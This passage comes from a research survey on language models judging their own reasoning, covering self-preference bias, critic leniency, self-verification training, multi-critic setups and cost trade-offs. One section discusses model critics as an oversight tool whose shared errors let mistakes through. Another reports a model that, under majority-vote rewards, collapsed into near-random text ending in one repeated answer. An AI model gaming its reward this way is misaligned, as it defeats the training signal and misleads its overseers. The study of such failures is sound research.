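Each of the six models judged all 20,394 wrong answers that the six had written, for a total of 122,364 judgements. Each judgement took place in a new conversation that did not identify the answer's author. Jin and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate the effect of a critic judging its own mistake from differences in how lenient the critics were, how convincing each author's mistakes were, and how hard the questions were.

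The odds of accepting a mistake are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it. An odds ratio of 2 means that these odds double when the critic made the mistake itself. The measured ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, all highly significant. If a critic would accept half of another model's comparable mistakes, these ratios imply that it would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

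A second experiment tested whether models favour their own mistakes in particular or their own answers in general. All six models judged 1,200 answers again, half of them right and half wrong. The last two columns of the table show how much more often, after adjustment, each model accepted its own answers than other models'.

| Model | Odds ratio, own mistakes | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
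|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14 points | 13 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36 points | 10 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 6 points | 13 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13 points | 14 points |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 19 points | 5 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18 points | 8 points |

On average, the models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger when those answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Jin and colleagues conclude that models' general preference for their own answers can't fully explain why they accept their own mistakes. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Gemma accounts for much of the average, and Phi-4 shows the opposite pattern. Measured in odds instead of percentage points, the preference was stronger for wrong answers in only two of the six models, and no model's result was significant after correction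 for multiple tests. So these models do favour their own answers, but it isn't clear that they favour wrong answers more than right ones.

Which is true hardly matters when a model is used to filter its own answers. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the six models accepted an average of 74% of their own wrong answers and about 81% of their own right ones. Because the two rates are so close, a model's acceptance of an answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

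### Three possible causes

A model might accept its own mistakes because it has a gap in its knowledge, prefers text like its own, or judges all text leniently. These causes can produce similar acceptance rates, but some experiments help separate them.

A model with a gap in its knowledge can make the same mistake as a critic that it made as a generator. Jin and colleagues tested this by having the model solve questions again without seeing its earlier wrong answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the original mistake or was compatible with it. In a stricter count, only 8% of the new answers were right. A critic that checks an answer by solving the problem again would therefore approve most of its own mistakes, even if it had no preference for its own work. It would also tend to approve its own right answers, because it would usually reach those again too. This could produce the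 preferences in the table for both right and wrong answers.

A preference for familiar text would mean that the model accepts an answer partly because it resembles what the model would have written. Lu and colleagues' results on similarity fit this explanation, but they also fit a knowledge gap, since models that write similar solutions have probably learned many of the same errors. A better test would have a second model rewrite a wrong solution in its own style, keeping the mistake, and then check whether the model that wrote the original still accepted it.

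*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against a preference for familiar text. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answered 7,227 trivia questions in a few words, stated its confidence, and then judged its answers. Its stated confidence predicted whether it would accept a wrong answer, but the probability it had given the answer's text did not. If familiarity drove acceptance, the model should have accepted wrong answers more often when it had given them a high probability. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model judges answers partly by information that it doesn't use to generate them. Short factual answers leave little room for style, though, so familiarity could still matter in longer solutions.

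General leniency was easier to see. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of its answers were correct, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy to about 82%, a gain of only 6 points.

But Gemma's leniency towards wrong answers depended on how plausible they were, not simply on who had written them. Kumaran and colleagues took 1,929 of the questions and had GPT-4o write three false answers to each. One was plausible, one was related to the topic but clearly wrong, and one came from an unrelated subject. The prompt attributed these answers to a "candidate". Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones.

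Gemma still accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions, more than any other kind. Favouritism might explain this, but a knowledge gap could account for much or all of the difference between 31% and 59%. Gemma's own wrong answers all came from questions it had failed, while the false answers from GPT-4o covered all 1,929 questions, most of which Gemma could answer. A false answer is much easier to reject when you know the right one. Comparing the two rates only on questions Gemma had failed would show how much of the difference the knowledge gap explains.

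Another experiment shows that models sometimes miss mistakes that they have the knowledge to catch. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. At that level, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was in the user's message would reach it only 28% of the time when the same error was in its own reply. A lack of knowledge can't explain that difference. Han cites the 64.5% figure as evidence that a generator and its critic share blind spots, but the models could often correct the planted errors when a user seemed to have made them.

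Self-feedback search should largely avoid this problem, because it usually shows the step to the critic in a new prompt instead of having the model continue its own reply. It doesn't avoid the others, because a new prompt can't give the model knowledge it lacks or make it a stricter judge. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

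### What is known about steps

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whole answers. Lu et al., Jin et al. and Kumaran et al. had models judge complete answers, and Tsui measured whether models recovered in time to reach the right final answer. Among these studies of self-judgement, only Pandit et al. have human verdicts on individual steps, and those steps come from finished olympiad proofs.

In that study, 58% of the 1,860 steps were correct. The last two columns of the table were calculated from the critics' acceptance rates using the formula for verifier gain. The figures combine proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so they show how well each critic judges proofs in general, not how well it judges its own.

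| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Accuracy of accepted steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 86% | 28 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 85% | 27 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 71% | 13 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% | 60% | 2 points |

The differences come almost entirely from leniency towards wrong steps.

When three models judged their own and each other's proofs, Gemini caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own proofs than in the others'. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's mistakes may simply have been hard to spot. Gemini also accepted 93% of its own correct steps, compared with 85% of GPT-5's. All three models, including Claude, were best at catching Claude's mistakes. Three models are too few to support a general rule, but the results show that a model isn't always worst at judging itself.

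Judging steps in a finished proof also differs from judging them during a search. With a finished proof, the critic is given every step, and each step that builds on a mistake counts as wrong, so finding one mistake can help it label several steps correctly. During a search, the critic has to catch the first wrong step before later steps build on it. When Pandit and colleagues had critics name the first wrong step, GPT-5 found it in 63% of the flawed proofs, Gemini in 53% and Llama in 1%.

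The three causes would also harm a search to different degrees. Leniency would badly hurt a depth-first search with a cutoff but might not hurt a beam search, which only needs the scores to rank steps correctly. A knowledge gap is worse for both, since it can lead the critic to rank a wrong step above a correct one. A preference for familiar text might matter less within a search than in a comparison of different models' outputs, because the candidates all come from one generator and probably have a similar style.

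Few experiments have measured what a search loses when a model judges its own steps. When tests of PANEL and the Game of 24 replaced a model's own step judgements with those of a larger or smaller Llama, they showed no penalty for self-judgement. But neither included an equally capable critic from another model family, which is the comparison needed to measure the loss. Even a small difference in how often the two critics accept wrong steps could matter, because errors add up along a path.

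### Self-critique as oversight

People also use model critics for oversight, to find out which outputs of an AI system they should distrust. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes one language model checking another's output as "now a default instrument of AI oversight". A search benefits if the critic raises accuracy on average, but a person who relies on the critic's approval also needs to know how many mistakes it lets through. In the example at the start of this section, a critic with a false positive rate of 0.6 raises accuracy from 60% to 69%, but it also approves 24 of the 40 wrong answers, and nothing distinguishes them from the 54 right answers it approves.

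Repeating the process can leave mistakes in place. Over five rounds, Jin and colleagues had small models answer questions about medical images, judge their own answers, and use those judgements as feedback for the next attempt. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the answers that were wrong at first were still wrong at the end and judged correct by the model. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Jin and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer more dangerous in medicine than rejecting a right one, because it endorses a wrong finding or diagnosis. The rates probably don't apply to text or to larger models, since medical images are difficult for small models and the same study found that they accepted far fewer wrong answers about ordinary photographs.

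Some mistakes that models share can be detected without an answer key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* had two models judge the same fixed claims. If both accept a false claim and also accept the true claim that contradicts it, the contradiction shows that they have made a mistake. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts are consistent, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Reading the models' internal activity did not solve the problem, because errors in those readings were at least as correlated as errors in the written verdicts and were harder to detect. The study notes that errors may be even more correlated when one model judges text that the other has written. A model judging its own text is the extreme case, and there is no second model whose disagreement could reveal a mistake.

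Using several different models doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cites earlier findings that models' errors are substantially correlated, and that the correlation increases as models grow more capable. Han cites a panel of nine leading models from seven families whose judgements were worth only about two independent votes.

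*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems more encouraging. It tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 could check whether the work of AI agents met written requirements. The models' errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. But a low overlap can still be well above chance. If two critics each misjudge 10% of items independently, they will both misjudge 1% and at least one of them will misjudge 19%, an overlap of about 5%. So whether an overlap of 16% or 21% suggests independence depends on how often each critic was wrong. The figures show that each model correctly judged many of the items that another misjudged, which a second opinion from the same model may not do.

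## Can the losses be reduced?

Developers can train a model to judge its own work more strictly, add an outside judge, or let the model do all its checking within one long solution. These remedies address different causes of error, and most reintroduce outside information at some stage.

### Training one model to solve and to judge

Stepwise Think-Critique trains a model to critique each step right after writing it. Each critique is a short reason followed by a score of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Unlike in PANEL, the reason comes first, so it can influence the score.

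Xu and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. To teach it the format, they had GPT-5 critique its solutions step by step, then trained it to imitate the 5,056 examples that passed their filters. One filter removed examples in which GPT-5's verdict on the final answer disagreed with the answer key. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, with three rewards:

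- The reasoning reward is 1 if the final answer is right.
- The critique reward is 1 if the model's score for its own final answer agrees with the answer key. It affects only how the model writes critiques.
- The format reward is the share of steps followed by a properly formatted critique.

Nobody labels the earlier steps during this stage, so the model has to learn to judge them indirectly, as a way of judging the final answer correctly. The table shows the percentage of the time the model accepted its own work, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

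| Training | Right answers | Wrong answers | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-5's critiques | 98.8 | 88.6 | 94.3 | 68.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 95.7 | 78.8 | 93.9 | 68.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 89.8 | 57.4 | 85.1 | 42.7 |

The critique reward made the model much less lenient, but it still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. Keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from about 71% to roughly 79%. These figures exclude the 22% of solutions that ended without a readable verdict.

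The model judged individual steps about as well as separately trained critics. The harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and on wrong steps was 67.4, compared with 65.9 for the best of seven process reward models, six of which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reward models had the advantage of cutoffs tuned on the test labels, but most had been trained to score much longer steps. The labels came from GPT-5-mini, whose judgements might resemble the GPT-5 critiques used in training. This probably made little difference, because labels from Claude Opus 4.7 gave almost the same result on the AIME 2024 problems. Using one model for both solving and critiquing also took 28% less total computation than pairing a solver of the same size with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, and about 75% less than with a 7-billion-parameter one.

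The model's accuracy on problems rose from 41.2% to 48.4%, but the critiques it wrote while solving them don't seem to be the reason. The same trained model scored 48.5% when the prompt didn't ask for critiques. Ordinary reinforcement learning on answers might explain the whole improvement, and the main results don't compare the model with a solver trained without the critique reward. Xu and colleagues also didn't use the critiques to guide a search. When the model scores a step 0, it keeps writing and the step stays in the state. Whether this critic would improve a beam search hasn't been tested.

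Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models only to judge their own answers. In each round, the model answers a batch of mathematics questions and a program marks the answers against a key. The model then judges a selection of these answers and receives a reward for each verdict that matches the program's, but none for solving the problems. Half of the selected answers are right and half are wrong, so a model that accepts every answer gets only half the possible reward.

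The table compares this with ordinary training on answers and with alternating between the two. Solving accuracy is an average over six sets of mathematics problems, and judging accuracy is measured on solutions written by a different model. All figures are percentages.

| Qwen2.5 parameters | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Solving, alternating | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
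|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to judge solutions could solve problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and they wrote shorter solutions. The largest model used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem after training to judge, compared with 4,458 after training to solve. The similar accuracy is less surprising if neither kind of training changed accuracy much. On MATH500, majority votes by the smallest model were right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

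Training a model to judge made it a better judge than training it to solve did, but the advantage shrank quickly with size, from 16 points in the smallest model to less than one point in the largest. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to judge, but their 7-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested, is an exception. Training it to solve raised its judging accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%.

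Two further tests are closer to what a search requires. After the smallest model was trained to judge, combining its own verdicts with a majority vote raised scores by 0 to 3.4 points on four test sets. Before training, adding the verdicts made no real difference on three sets and lowered scores by 3.6 points on the fourth. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems. The model trained to judge reached the right answer from these flawed starts more often than the model trained to solve.

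Both Stepwise Think-Critique and this method use outside information during training but not during use. A search that used either model could meet the strict definition of wholly self-generated feedback, because changing the answer key during the search would have no effect. But the critic still depends on the answer key used in training, so both methods need a subject that has one. Both studies tested only mathematics, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to subjects without an answer key.

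Chen and colleagues also discard every question that the model gets wrong in all its attempts, because such questions are usually too hard for it to learn from. Those are the questions where it most likely lacks the necessary knowledge, so the training probably does more to reduce leniency than to fix mistakes caused by missing knowledge.

### Training on majority votes

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, removed the answer key from training as well. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and a program finds the most common final answer. The reward for a solution y is

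r(y) = 1 if its answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

If 18 of the 32 solutions to the shoe-shopping problem end in $144, those 18 get the reward. If 18 end in $160, which is wrong, they still get the reward, and any correct solutions get nothing. Agreement among the answers replaces a judgement, so the model never gives a verdict in words.

At first this worked well. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on recent competitions. At its best, each version was about twice as accurate as the original model. On two of the training sets, the method essentially matched reinforcement learning with the correct answers. On the third, a harder set called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually reached.

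When training on DAPO continued beyond 400 to 600 steps, accuracy collapsed even though the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree. Training on one of the easier sets eventually led to a similar collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent it:

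- *Stopping early.* Accuracy peaked at nearly the same time on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough, but this brings back some outside information.
- *Fixing the labels.* The original model votes once on every problem, and those answers stay the same throughout training. Giving one answer to everything no longer pays. Training was stable and about as effective, but wrong votes remain in the labels.
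- *Using easier problems.* Training on the third of DAPO where the model's answers agreed most often needed no answer key. Accuracy didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and it reached about the level of training on all of DAPO with correct answers.

None of these corrects a mistake that the model makes consistently, which training only reinforces.

The method may also add little to a system that already uses majority voting. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the test questions, without their answers, and then took a majority vote over 32 new solutions. This was only modestly better than a vote over the original model's solutions. Much of the benefit seems to come from making a single answer nearly as good as a vote, which saves computation later but does not produce a better critic.

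### Adding another judge

A simpler remedy is to use a critic from another model family. Such critics produced larger gains in the tests of 37 models, and switching to one takes no training. However, this requires access to a second model and only helps with mistakes that the second model can recognise.

In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) used several critics at once. Each critic is a language model whose prompt tells it what to check (such as the mathematics or the logic) and how (such as step by step or by rephrasing the solution). Each critic approves or rejects a finished answer, and the program returns the answer with the most approvals. A critic with a narrow check can miss other mistakes. In one example, a critic told to check unit conversions approved a wrong solution because the problem had no units to convert, but three of the five critics found the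 mistake.

The experiments used two models from 2024, Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, as critics. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over four test sets. Every method except the single answer chose among 16 candidates.

| Generator | Single answer | Majority vote | Critics from the same model | Critics from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 58.3 | 60.3 | 61.0 | 63.7 |
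| GPT-4o-mini | 63.8 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 68.5 |

Several critics based on the generator's own model did hardly better than a plain vote. Adding the second model as a critic helped Gemini-1.5-Flash, the weaker of the two, but not GPT-4o-mini, so the new critic's ability may matter as much as its independence. The differences are uncertain because each test set had only 100 to 300 questions.

Varying the checks had a small benefit of its own. A mixture of critics beat repeated use of the single best critic in seven of eight comparisons, usually by three points or less, and lost the eighth by six points. Lifshitz and colleagues chose which critics to include by testing them on questions with known answers, so even a set of critics from one model depended on some information from outside that model.

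The number of model calls grows with both the number of candidates and the number of critics. Writing 16 candidates and checking each with five critics takes 96 calls, 80 of them for checking. When few calls were available, the method did worse than voting because it used most of them for checking. With up to 256 candidates, it raised Gemini-1.5-Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics from 52.7% to 69%, while voting and a trained reward model levelled off at about 61%.

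Where a verifier program exists, it uses far fewer resources, and it can help even if it can check only finished answers. In the earlier example of an eight-step problem, a search with a fairly accurate critic got every step right only 5% of the time. If a sound verifier rejects the final answer, the search can run again. Twenty independent runs would solve 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of such problems. But the verifier can't recover a correct path that the critic discards in every run.

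A program can judge a model's answers better than the model itself does, even if the program isn't perfectly sound. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five reasoning models each write three programs for each of 100 competition problems. In 457 of the 500 cases (one model on one problem), at least one of the three programs was correct. The researchers then compared ways to choose among the same programs.

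| Method of choosing | Correct choices out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the programs picks one | 376 |
| The same, but with the first program kept if the model makes no usable choice | 437 |
| The program that passes the most public examples | 453 |

Public examples are the few sample inputs and outputs that come with a problem. A wrong program can pass them all, but testing programs against them missed only four of the available correct solutions and reduced the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. Self-judgement lost 77 cases, 61 of them because the judge returned no usable choice rather than because it judged badly.

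In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, Yang and colleagues found little difference between self-judgement and voting. Self-judgement chose the correct answer in 186 of 292 cases, and a vote over the same three answers did so in 182, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting cost 12% to 21% less.

### Checking within one long chain

A reasoning model may not need a separate search. It can propose a step, find a problem, write "wait" and return to an earlier point, all in one continuous solution. The model still acts as both generator and critic, but it switches between these roles without a new prompt. It also decides which states to extend or drop, instead of leaving that to a fixed program.

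When a model searches and judges its steps within a single chain of thought, it can use the reason for a failure to choose what to try next, and it doesn't have to reread the whole state for every judgement. But abandoned steps stay in the state, where they can still influence later ones, and the model has already seen the argument for each step when it judges that step. There may also be no explicit verdict for a person or program to inspect. Outside information usually enters during training, when the model is rewarded for correct answers.

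Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, worked out when changing course should help. Suppose the model picks approach i with probability πᵢ, and a single attempt with that approach succeeds with probability θᵢ. After a failure, the model switches to another approach with probability ρ. Compared with always trying the same approach again, its chance of success within two attempts changes by

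ρ · Σ πᵢ · (1 − θᵢ) · (θ̄₋ᵢ − θᵢ)

where θ̄₋ᵢ is the average success rate of the other approaches. Suppose the model picks algebra 70% of the time, with a success rate of 20%, and otherwise draws a diagram, with a success rate of 60%. Always switching after a failure raises its chance of success from 50% to 68%. If the two success rates are the other way round, switching lowers it from 70% to 68%. Going back therefore helps when failure suggests that the model chose a poor approach.

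The formula assumes that the model can detect a failed attempt, which is the critic's role. A model that accepts a wrong answer won't write "wait" and try another approach, however good its other approaches are. Choraria and colleagues didn't test the formula, partly because it is hard to tell whether a model that writes "wait" has really changed its approach.

Some methods fall between a fixed search and a single chain. In Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu's *LLM-First Search* (2025), the model rates the possible moves and also decides when to leave its current path. A program stores the unused moves and returns to the highest-rated one when the model leaves a path. On Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with other targets, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 79% of the seven-number problems with this method, compared with 41% when Monte Carlo tree search controlled the search.

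Part of that advantage may come from badly chosen settings in the rival search. On small Sudoku grids, Monte Carlo tree search with GPT-4o solved every puzzle when the constant c, which controls exploration, was 0.5, but only 2% of them when c was 1. Herr and colleagues avoid having to choose c, but their program offers only legal moves, so the model doesn't do all the checking itself.

Fixed procedures can also waste computation or fail to use it. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) added a quick check of whether a step needs alternatives, and the search wrote a single continuation when it didn't. The check cut tokens, model calls and running time by 75% to 85% on two sets of mathematics problems, often with little or no loss of accuracy, so most steps in those problems probably didn't need a search. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila and Maurya, 2026), by contrast, a search that merges similar states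 discarded so many paths that it ran out of states to extend and couldn't use a larger token budget.

### Comparisons at equal computation

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, tested whether models do better by backtracking within one chain or by making many short attempts. They trained very small models, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each puzzle, one model learned from written records of depth-first searches, including the dead ends. The other was trained only on correct solutions and made many attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. At equal computation, the backtracking model did worse on Countdown and better on Sudoku.

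Some of the losses may come from the quality of the searches that the models imitated. The depth-first program solved only 57% of the Countdown problems but 98% of the Sudoku puzzles, where it also used standard human strategies. Qin and colleagues found that the Countdown model copied the program's inefficient search. Leaving one step out of the written records made the Countdown model about as good as the model that made short attempts, and reinforcement learning also improved the backtracking models. The comparison gives the short attempts a perfect judge without counting the computation that judging takes, so it favours them wherever answers are hard to check.

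Studies of ordinary language models disagree about whether to build on earlier attempts or start afresh. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on three benchmarks. With equal numbers of tokens, chains that built on earlier attempts beat a majority vote over independent attempts in 95.6% of the configurations. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues instead that models without special training tend to get stuck and repeat the same answers, and that most earlier evidence favours independent attempts.

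The type of model may account for some of the disagreement. Choraria and colleagues compared self-critique with fresh attempts on 1,024 hard mathematics problems, using the same token budget. Critique mostly helped or made no difference in models that had received instruction or reasoning training, but it often harmed base models. They attribute this to base models trying a wider range of approaches, and so losing more when they spend tokens on refining a few. However, critique began only after an attempt known to be wrong, so the models didn't have to discover that they had made a mistake.

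Yang and colleagues counted the price of every call, including calls to judge steps. The table shows their results for 60 mathematics problems with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a low-cost reasoning model, and for a single attempt by the stronger Claude Opus 5.5.

| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one long attempt | 46 | 5.1 cents |
| Flash, one attempt with critique and revision | 48 | 9.6 cents |
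| Flash, three attempts and its own choice | 52 | 17.6 cents |
| Opus 5.5, one long attempt | 57 | 10.3 cents |

At these prices, it was better to pay for one attempt by the stronger model, Opus, than for Flash to make three attempts and judge them itself. Flash costs about half as much outside peak hours, so its three attempts would then be slightly cheaper than Opus's one, but still less accurate. Across all five low-cost models, three attempts with self-judgement scored an average of 4.0 points higher than one long attempt, but cost more than three times as much.

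Explicit search can still help a reasoning model when the critic is good. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) used a separately trained value model to choose between blocks of text in long chains of thought. This raised accuracy and matched standard methods with less computation.

None of these studies compares one long chain from a reasoning model with an explicit search that uses equal computation and has the same model judge the steps. That comparison would show whether separate judgements add anything to the checking the model already does.

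| Arrangement | Who generates | Who judges | Where outside information enters | Which errors remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feedback search by prompting | One model | The same model | Any example verdicts in the prompt | Mistakes from gaps in knowledge or leniency |
| Training in both roles | One model | The same model | Answer keys in training, sometimes with a stronger model's critiques | Many wrong answers still accepted, especially where knowledge is missing |
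| Training on majority votes | One model | Agreement among its own answers | Nowhere, unless known answers decide when to stop | Consistent mistakes, and collapse if training runs too long |
| Critics from other models | One model | One or more other models | Every judgement | Mistakes that the models share |
| Program that checks finished answers | One model | The same model for steps, the program for answers | The end of each search | Good paths discarded early, and faults the program doesn't test for |
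| One long chain | One model | The same model as it writes | Usually answer keys in training | Mistakes it doesn't notice, and repeated returns to the same answer |
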